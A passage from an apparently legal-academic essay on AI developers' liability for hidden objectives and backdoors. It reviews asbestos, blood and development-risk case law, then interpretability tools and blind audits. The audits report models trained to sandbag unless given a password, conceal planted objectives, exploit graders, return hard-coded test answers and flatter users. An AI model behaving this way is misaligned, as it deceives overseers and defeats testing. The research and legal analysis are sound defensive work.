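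These are research tools, and a court might hesitate to call any of them an ordinary and simple test. But the courts did not require glassmakers' tests to be infallible. If a scan is inexpensive and catches crude backdoors, a court might expect a careful company to run it even though a skilled attacker could evade it.

Many other companies reach a model only through an interface, sending it text and receiving its replies while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The closest precedent is *O'Rourke v. Day & Night W. H. Co*, in which Barnard (1939) considered another exploding water heater. The heater company bought its safety valves from a specialist. Each valve had about twenty parts sealed inside a brass casting, and nobody at the heater company was qualified to examine the inside. The company checked each valve from the outside and tested it twice under working conditions. The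 court held that this was enough, because opening the valve would have ruined its delicate adjustment.

A company with interface access could make the same argument. It would still have to test the model in the conditions its customers will face, as the heater company did, but it could not reasonably be expected to examine weights it cannot see. The comparison is imperfect, because the valve had to stay sealed to work, whereas a developer keeps its weights private by choice and could inspect them without harming the model. In Barnard, there was also evidence that the valve maker had inspected the parts and tested the finished valve, and nothing suggested that the heater company could have added to this by looking inside. A company that builds on a closed model would be in a stronger position if it had asked what internal inspections the developer had done and, like the bottler, obtained a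 guarantee.

None of this relieves the developer that trained the model. Cardozo left open whether a component maker could be liable to the final user. Sixteen years later, Crouch held that it could, and that it could not escape liability because the bottler would probably run tests too. That reasoning is especially strong for a closed model, because only the developer can look inside it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly treats an AI system as a stack of layers and assigns liability for each layer to whoever controls it.

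A developer of a general-purpose model could have a defence if a customer put a sound model to an unsuitable use. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* quotes a passage saying that suppliers of versatile goods such as chains and valves cannot be expected to become experts in every product that might contain them. But the passage concerns inherently safe components, and a model with a backdoor is already unsafe when the customer receives it.

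## How much science is a manufacturer presumed to know?

Buick and the chair maker lost because they skipped simple inspections. An AI developer faces harder choices about inspection, because researchers are still inventing ways to inspect models and finding out how models go wrong. A court has to decide how much of that research to presume the developer knew, and whether that includes papers nobody at the firm has read.

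### An expert's knowledge

American courts worked out much of the answer in lawsuits over asbestos. Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969, and breathed in asbestos dust throughout. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates thought it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1969 and with mesothelioma, a cancer, in 1970, and he died before his lawsuit went to trial.

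In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the jury's verdict against six of them. Judge Wisdom wrote that the law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. At a minimum, it must keep up with scientific discoveries, and courts presume that it knows what they reveal. It must also test its own product rather than wait for others to discover the danger, and the amount of research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved".

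The asbestos companies had not kept up with the medical journals, which had described asbestosis in textile workers from the 1920s and in insulation workers as early as 1934. None of the companies had ever tested how its products affected the people who installed them.

The asbestos manufacturers relied on a 1945 study of naval shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers in that study had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on a study in which testers tried ordinary prompts and found no hidden objectives. An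 expert would know that ordinary prompts can easily miss a hidden objective.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Judge Wisdom limited the duty to warn to dangers that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer may argue that no scientist could have discovered the danger at the time, which American lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. Courts have disagreed about whether to allow this defence under strict liability.

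In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to excuse asbestos manufacturers for not knowing that their products were dangerous. Asbestos workers and the families of dead workers had brought six cases. For the sake of argument, the judges accepted the manufacturers' claim that the danger to people outside asbestos textile mills had been unknown to medical science. Justice Pashman wrote for the court that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, so the maker's excuse for not knowing is irrelevant. He acknowledged in a footnote that "imputing" knowledge to a manufacturer is a legal fiction, much as it is under Louisiana's code.

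Pashman's best argument was that manufacturers help determine what is knowable. An industry that spends little on safety research leaves dangers undiscovered, and the state-of-the-art defence then protects it from liability for them. To be fair to the injured, a court would have to work out what scientists would have known if the industry had spent the proper amount in earlier years. Pashman expected a trial on that question to be slow and expensive, and he doubted that jurors would follow it.

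This argument is stronger for AI. Doctors with no connection to the asbestos companies could examine workers' lungs, but independent researchers cannot examine a closed model's weights unless the developer lets them. The developer therefore has more control over what anyone can find out than the asbestos companies had.

The New Jersey Supreme Court partly retreated from *Beshada* two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had grown in grey, and she blamed Declomycin, an antibiotic that her father, a doctor, had given her as a small child. Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and the court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that the state still denied asbestos makers the defence that the danger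 had been unknowable.

*Feldman* still requires manufacturers to prove that they could not reasonably have obtained the information, whereas in negligence the injured person has to prove that the manufacturer could have. Relevant information includes complaints from doctors and consumers as well as scientific papers. A manufacturer may have to warn of a harm before researchers have proved that its product causes it.

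Lederle, which made Declomycin, had more than early signs of a problem by November 1962, when it proposed to the American drug regulator that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about discoloured teeth. The regulator saw too little evidence against Declomycin in particular, and Lederle sold it without the warning for most of 1963. Schreiber found no regulation that prevented Lederle from adding the warning anyway, and the court ordered a new trial.

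Carl Anderson, an electrician, said he had developed lung disease after working around asbestos in a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Justice Panelli of the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers accused of failing to warn could present evidence that nobody knew or could have known of the risk. Without that rule, he wrote, a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product. He also cited an earlier prescription drug case, in which the court had feared that companies would hold back new products if later science could increase their liability. Most states that had considered the question took the same position.

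Under comment m to section 2 of the 1998 *Restatement*, an injured person who claims that a design or warning was defective must show that manufacturers in the field knew of the risk or should have known. The comment also presumes that a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

The majority is right about warnings, since a developer cannot describe a flaw that nobody has imagined. But Pashman's argument is a good reason to set a high bar for calling a flaw unknowable. If a developer keeps outside researchers away from its model, never inspects the weights, and then argues that nobody could have discovered the flaw, it has helped create the ignorance it relies on. A court could reject that defense under comment m, without going as far as *Beshada*, by asking what reasonable testing would have shown.

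### Europe's development-risk defence

Europe's equivalent is the development-risk defence, which manufacturers find harder to use. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces it to thalidomide. A German company sold the drug from 1957 without trials on animals or people, and doctors prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy. About 4,000 babies in Germany had malformations as a result. In 1976 the European Commission proposed making manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Governments disagreed, and the 1985 product liability directive gave manufacturers a defence for such defects but let each country remove it.

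Britain's version of the defence depended on whether a maker of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), mainly because British courts had to read the wording in line with the directive and nobody had shown that they would do otherwise. But the court also gave the directive a strict interpretation.

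A manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge of the time. The court said the producer "is presumed to have been informed" of that knowledge, so neither its industry's usual practice nor its own ignorance is an excuse. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means.

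Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find it. Lawyers have called this the Manchuria exception ever since. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has made it harder for manufacturers to plead such ignorance.

The European Union's 2024 directive keeps the defence but extends the period it covers. Under the old directive, courts look at the state of knowledge when the product entered circulation. Article 11 of the new one adds the period during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers therefore stays in control until it withdraws the model.

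Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027. In June researchers publish the first method that could reveal a certain kind of backdoor, and in September an attacker uses such a backdoor in the chatbot to destroy customers' family photographs. The developer could argue under the old rule that nobody could have found the backdoor in January, but under the new rule it would also have to explain why it did nothing after June. The directive joins the two times with "or", but adding the second would be pointless if a manufacturer could choose whichever suited it.

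An attack in March would be a harder case, because the developer still controlled the model when the method appeared in June. The developer might lose the defence under a literal reading of the new wording. It would be more sensible for a court to consider only what was known by the time of the injury, since a later discovery could not have prevented it.

The directive also narrows a related defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that released a retrained model therefore could not escape liability for a new hidden objective by showing that the later training had produced it.

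The position is less clear for a developer that publishes its weights for download. It can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A court would have to decide whether offering one amounts to an "ability to supply" updates. If it does, the developer's control might last for years after people have copied the model onto their own machines.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product does not mention software.

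National laws may also differ on the defence itself. A country can keep an existing law that makes manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the Commission by 9 December. Spain has had such a law for food and medicines. A country can also introduce a new law of this kind for specific categories of product, if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. It must first notify the Commission, then wait up to six months for an opinion. When the directive was still a draft, Izquierdo Grau thought this freedom was essential so that countries could deny the defence to makers of AI products.

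### Infected blood

None of this settles whether a manufacturer loses the defence once scientists know about a kind of defect, or only once they can find it in the individual item. The leading judgment on this is the English High Court's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products since March 1988. They sued under the British law based on the 1985 directive, and the blood authorities conceded that blood was a product.

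Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood gave patients a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B. At first they had no test for the virus responsible, only "surrogate" tests for indirect signs such as a raised liver enzyme. Japan had introduced a direct test by December 1989, but Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

The first direct test caught about 90% of donations carrying the most common strain in Britain, which accounted for some 40% of infections, but only about 30% of donations carrying other strains. Overall, it would have found about 54% of infected donations (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%).

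The authorities admitted that they had known some blood was infected, but argued that no accessible knowledge would have enabled them to find the virus in the particular bag a patient received. The patients replied that a producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so at its own expense.

Mr Justice Burton agreed with the patients. He reasoned that the defence was meant to protect producers from liability for unknown risks so that innovation would not be discouraged, and that the authorities' reading would protect them from liability for known risks too. He relied on Tesauro's view that a producer must bear foreseeable risks, which it can prepare for by doing more research or buying insurance. He concluded that known risks do not qualify for the defence "even if unavoidable in the particular product".

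Germany's highest civil court had reached the same result over a bottle of mineral water that exploded because of a crack nobody could have detected. People had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could explode, so the bottler could not use the defence. A court in Amsterdam, however, had allowed the defence in the case of a patient who received blood infected with HIV. The blood had been donated too early for the available tests to detect the virus, and the court accepted that a newer test was not yet developed enough for screening donations. Burton was not sure that anyone in that case had raised the point about known risks.

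He accepted that a producer could use the defence the first time a problem appeared, but not for any later item once accessible information had revealed the problem.

The patients also had to show that the blood was defective, meaning less safe than the public was entitled to expect. Burton held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He gave no weight to doctors' knowledge of the risk, because they had not shared it with the public. He also held that whether the authorities could have avoided the infections was irrelevant to this question, though he still examined the evidence on it. A later English judge, in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant, thought that courts could consider avoidability when deciding whether a product was defective.

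English judgments do not bind courts in the European Union. But Burton was interpreting the European directive, and the new directive describes the defence in similar terms.

### Is a hidden objective a known risk?

Researchers have planted hidden objectives in models, so the idea that a model might have one is public knowledge. A developer sued in Europe over a hidden objective would have to persuade the court that this does not make hidden objectives a known risk in Burton's sense.

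Izquierdo Grau argues that some unpredictability is implicit in any product containing AI and so cannot count as an unknown risk, which would leave that developer little chance of using the defence. This argument seems too broad, because any drug company knows that a new drug may have unexpected side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to rule out the defence, the defence would not cover even the drugs that prompted it. European legislators also decided to treat software as a product and keep the defence, which would be odd if they thought it could never apply to AI.

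Still, the knowledge need not be very detailed. Doctors could recognise the new hepatitis as a risk of transfusion before they had a test for the virus. By the same reasoning, an injured person should only have to show published evidence that a certain kind of training tends to produce a certain kind of hidden objective, not that anyone understood how the objective forms inside a model's weights. For instance, if researchers had already reported that models trained with an automatic grader can learn to pursue high scores from the grader, a developer that trained a model this way could not call that result an unknown risk.

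A developer could fairly object that planting a hidden objective in a model proves only that a model can have one, whereas doctors had seen real patients fall ill. That objection weakens with each report of a hidden objective that nobody planted. The objection does not help the developer with sycophancy, which the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases say they have experienced, or with backdoors from poisoned data, which arise through planting.

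The developer could also argue that each new model is a new product, so knowing about flaws in older models does not mean knowing about flaws in the new one, just as knowing an older drug's side effects does not mean knowing a new drug's. The injured person would say that a new model is more like the next bag of blood. Which comparison fits depends on how much the developer changed. A developer that used the same training method with more data should expect the same kinds of flaw, while one that used a new method has a better claim that the flaw was unknown.

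Under Burton's reasoning, a product may not be defective if the public fully knows about its risk and accepts it, as people do with alcohol. But doctors' knowledge of infected blood was not enough. A technical paper on hidden objectives could therefore deprive a developer of the development-risk defence without lowering the standard of safety that the public is entitled to expect. To lower that standard, the developer would have to tell ordinary users about the risk in terms they understood, and they would have to accept it.

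### Published, unconfirmed and secret methods

If courts follow Burton, a developer loses the European defence once the risk is known, even if nobody has a method for finding the flaw. Detection methods matter more if a court prefers the Amsterdam approach, or if nobody had described that kind of flaw. They also matter in American cases that depend on what reasonable testing would have revealed. In these situations, how much a method counts against a developer depends on who could have used it and how well it worked.

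Suppose researchers have published a scanner for backdoors, along with its code, and it works on models as large as the developer's. A European court would treat the method as accessible even if no developer had adopted it. An American court following *Borel* would presume that the developer knew about it, although in a negligence claim the injured person would still have to show that a careful developer would have used it. If the scanner catches crude backdoors but misses those designed to evade it, a developer whose model contains an evasive backdoor could still argue, under the Amsterdam approach, that nobody could have found it.

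A method that has been shown to work only on small models is more like the newer HIV test in Amsterdam, because it exists but may not be ready for use. Here *Borel* is more demanding than the European defence, because it requires a manufacturer to test its own product. If only a few companies have very large models, outsiders cannot find out whether the method works on them, so a developer should not be able to rely on the fact that nobody has tried.

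The position is less certain when one group has published a method for detecting a danger and nobody has confirmed that it works. Reports of the danger itself are a separate matter. Tesauro thought that one isolated scientific opinion that a product was hazardous could make the risk foreseeable. In *Feldman*, Schreiber cited with approval a case that required a warning because two leading researchers had made preliminary findings on the danger of smoking while taking the contraceptive pill. So one credible paper reporting that a training method produces hidden objectives could put a developer on notice, even before anyone repeats the experiment.

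A single paper describing a detector is weaker evidence of what a developer should have known. A detector that does not work could not have revealed the flaw, and Schreiber's standard covers only "reliable" information. But a developer can often test the detector by planting a flaw in a copy of its model and seeing whether the detector finds it. If the model could do serious harm and this test is cheap, the duty to test in proportion to the danger should usually include it. If the detector misses the planted flaw, the developer has good evidence that the method would not have exposed the real one either. If the detector finds it, the developer has confirmed the method and can hardly ignore it.

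A laboratory may also develop a method and keep it secret. The High Court of Justice briefly considered this in the blood case, where Burton suggested that the modern version of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory. He did not need to decide the point, but if he was right, other developers could still use the defence. American law would probably protect them too, because they could not reasonably have obtained the method.

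The accessibility rule should not protect the laboratory itself. The rule protects producers from being held to knowledge they had no means of getting, and this laboratory already had the knowledge. Its lawyers might argue that the European test is objective and ignores what any individual producer knows, so a secret method counts against nobody, but that reading would defeat the rule's purpose. In an American court, the laboratory's own findings could show that it actually knew of the danger, as Lederle's letter to the regulator did.

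Secrecy is also a matter of degree. If the laboratory's researchers describe the method at a conference, competitors may learn enough to reproduce it. If the laboratory sells inspections to other developers without revealing how they work, those developers can no longer say they had no way to find the flaw.

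## What can a developer find by looking inside a model?

Presuming that a developer knew every workable inspection method achieves little if those methods don't find defects. Researchers have developed several methods, all of which start from a model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes text. The methods differ considerably in what an inspector needs to begin and how much a positive result proves.

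### How the methods work

A linear probe tests for one suspected thing. Suppose a developer wants to know when its model is being deceptive. It collects some replies that it knows to be honest and some that it knows to be dishonest, runs them all through the model, and records the activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on at one layer. A short program then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For any new reply, the probe computes

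*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

and converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the layer had only two units, with activations of 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a *b* of −1, the score would be 2.5 and the probability of deception about 92%. A real layer has thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same and costs almost nothing.

A high score on a probe means only that the activations resemble those from one group of examples. If the dishonest examples were also longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. A developer also has to suspect deception before it can build a probe for it.

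A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples and no suspicion. It is a separate network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. Its first half turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every number is zero. Its second half rebuilds the original as

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature. In the standard version, training reduces the total

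‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt copy. The second penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hope the penalty will lead each feature to represent one recognisable idea.

An inspector then looks up the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels the feature with a guess about what they have in common, perhaps "criticism of governments". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the point where the process becomes less reliable. The set of features can also be incomplete, so finding no feature for deception does not show that the model never deceives.

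Circuit tracing produces a diagram of how a model's features lead from a prompt to its reply. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable stand-ins, run a single prompt, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to show that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 had already picked out "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet. They got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method works on one prompt at a time, it can explain a backdoor only to somebody who already has the trigger.

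Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. The inspector averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *v*. While the model is writing, the inspector adds a multiple of *v* to its activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. If the replies change as predicted, the inspector has shown that the direction influences behaviour, which neither a probe nor a feature label can establish. But a large α may cause behaviour that the model would never show without steering.

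Newer tools describe activations in words. One of these, the activation oracle, is a copy of the model retrained to answer questions about activations. As *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, the inspector inserts recorded activations into slots in the oracle's prompt and asks a question in ordinary English. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, so the accuracy of its answers about a flaw they don't know about depends on how well that training generalizes.

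*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoided that limit by using two copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to supply a correct description. The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilt activations are no more accurate than always using the average activation, and 1 if they are perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

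The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched anything that affects behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of the rabbit couplet, took the description written at the end of that line, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The second copy of the model turned both versions of the description into activations, and they used the difference between these activations as a steering direction. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time.

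The descriptions can be wrong, though. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an autoencoder may name a king the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim repeated over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the training goal, which measures only whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description. Training therefore does not penalize a false statement if the second copy has learned to turn it into the right activation.

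Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by having another model reward true statements near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Describing every word of a long transcript also takes a lot of computation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that describing 5% of positions was nearly as good as describing all of them on three of their four datasets.

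### Blind audits of models with a planted flaw

Researchers test these methods in blind audits, where investigators search a model for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the process that scored its answers and to conceal this objective, then gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The exercise included no models without a planted flaw, so it doesn't measure how often investigators report a flaw that isn't there.

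Later work on the same model shows more clearly what internal access adds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model, and agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents without one. The agents with the autoencoder could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem, which earlier investigators had relied on. This is useful for a company that has downloaded somebody else's weights, but a developer normally has its own training data to search.

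AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including deference to users who are wrong and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on sample conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

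The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which was behavioural. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format.

Internal tools helped only on some models. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents and its training against confession was mild, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. When the behaviour came from sample conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On models with stricter training against confession, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent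 investigated them.

Results for individual models varied far more than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8 by showing features related to regulation and criticism of government, which the agent then asked about. An activation oracle raised it to 14, and two behavioural tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. It usually did so by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who mentioned working there.

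Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. An injured person trying to prove that an inspection would have exposed a flaw would face the same difficulty, because an inspector can have evidence of a flaw and still miss it.

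The AuditBench numbers probably understate what a developer could do today, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and later agents may make better use of the tools. They may also overstate it, because the agent knew that every model had something wrong with it and was allowed ten guesses. A developer examining a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, and would have to investigate each guess before acting.

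### When some of the models are sound

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a blind audit that did include sound models. The audit, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities by underperforming on tests. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. One of these, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on nearly everything. The other three were sound, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek, to mislead the investigators, and padded the third with layers that did nothing.

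A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. They could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also retrain the models. They reported how likely they thought it was that each model was concealing something:

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
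| Cedar | Concealing | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealing | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the investigators classified one model out of five correctly. They flagged all three sound models and recommended releasing only Cedar, which was defective. In the second phase they got two right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that so few models cannot establish a general detection or false alarm rate. The first team was also trying to cause false alarms. An ordinary model would not have habits that somebody had chosen to fool a probe, though it might easily have odd habits of its own.

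Internal access would have helped more than the score suggests. The deception probes correctly pointed to one of the concealing models across many tests, and using them would have produced somewhat better answers. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the investigators could not tell which readings to trust, so they relied mostly on the transcripts.

The most effective technique was to train a concealing model on a single correct answer to a test question, which required access to the weights but no interpretability. This restored the full ability of both Cedar and Oak. The investigators ran out of time to try it on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't concealing anything, so it was more reliable for removing concealment than for detecting it. A developer worried about hidden skills could apply it before testing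 without needing to know whether the model was concealing anything.

Two studies, neither of which relied on a single planted flaw, help explain why internal tools do better than other methods in some audits and worse in others. *Pando* (2026) compares models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any internal method. Some internal methods had an advantage only when the model gave no explanation or a false one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that behavioural audits succeeded most often on models that mentioned the planted bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. On this evidence, internal inspection adds least when a model is candid, but a developer cannot assume candour in a model it suspects of having a hidden objective.

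### Sycophancy and other learned traits

A developer can sometimes find sycophancy through behavioural tests, without looking inside the model. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation reliably exposed the model that flattered its users. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to spot. The agent found it in 17 of 64 attempts through conversation, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read the results of Petri, an automated tool that holds long test conversations.

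Internal methods can show where a trait comes from. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with Anthropic on a way to turn a written description of a trait into a direction in a model's activations. For sycophancy, they told a model to be sycophantic in one set of prompts and not to be in another, then subtracted the average activations of the second set of replies from those of the first. Steering the model along this direction made it more or less sycophantic. They could also use the direction to flag, before training, data likely to make a model more sycophantic. A developer that trained on the flagged data anyway would find it hard to claim that it hadn't foreseen the resulting sycophancy.

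In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared sparse autoencoder features before and after the training and found several associated with malicious characters. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly and helped predict which models would show it. Retraining on a few hundred good examples was enough to correct a misbehaving model. A developer could therefore measure this feature in later models and repair the fault.

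The Anthropic method needs somebody to name the trait first, and the OpenAI researchers already knew which models had gone wrong. Later work also suggests limits on what activations reveal about a particular reply. If a model agrees with a user's false claim, a court might want to know whether the model was flattering the user or was mistaken. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simplified version of that problem. They misled a model with a false hint in a multiple-choice quiz, then checked whether descriptions of its activations showed that the hint had caused the wrong answer. Their improvements to the autoencoder raised most of its other scores but not its score on this test. They think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

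### Do the tools work on flaws that nobody planted?

Evidence from planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a flaw that develops gradually throughout training could be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that natural flaws could also be easier to find. They trained their models directly to underperform, which left no reasoning to read, whereas a model that plans its own deception might reveal it in its reasoning.

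In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). The simple probes also did better on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. A developer with a specific suspicion and labelled examples should therefore usually start with a probe. The result is not evidence against using sparse autoencoders to search for unknown flaws, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In December 2025 the same team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

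In the most direct test of natural behaviour, *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and found causes by experiment. For example, when asked to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had relied on the range suggested by the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

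Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was the same with agents from two other companies, and after a stronger model spent a night trying to improve how the agent used each tool. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the change did alter the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time.

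This is strong evidence that the tools are poor at explaining why a model did something. It is weaker evidence about whether they can find a flaw, because every prediction started from a transcript in which the behaviour had already appeared, and a developer looking for a backdoor has no such transcript. The experiment also shows that a developer who has seen a problem can investigate it fully by changing prompts, without internal tools, for one or two dollars.

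In a few cases, looking inside has also helped with a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The behaviour was visible from the outside, and the inspection led to its cause, a production error that a court could treat as a manufacturing defect.

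Bazzani and Mossing describe a case closer to a hidden objective. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, autoencoder descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Behavioural testing would have been very unlikely to reveal this. The descriptions can be false, so they do not prove on their own that the model was pursuing high scores, but they can help a developer decide where to look next. These cases do not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the same inspections missed.

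### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Inspection can completely miss one kind of flaw, a planted backdoor, and there is a mathematical proof of this. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a company that pays an outsider to train a classifier, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. They asked whether the outsider could plant a backdoor that the company could never detect, and they proved two main results.

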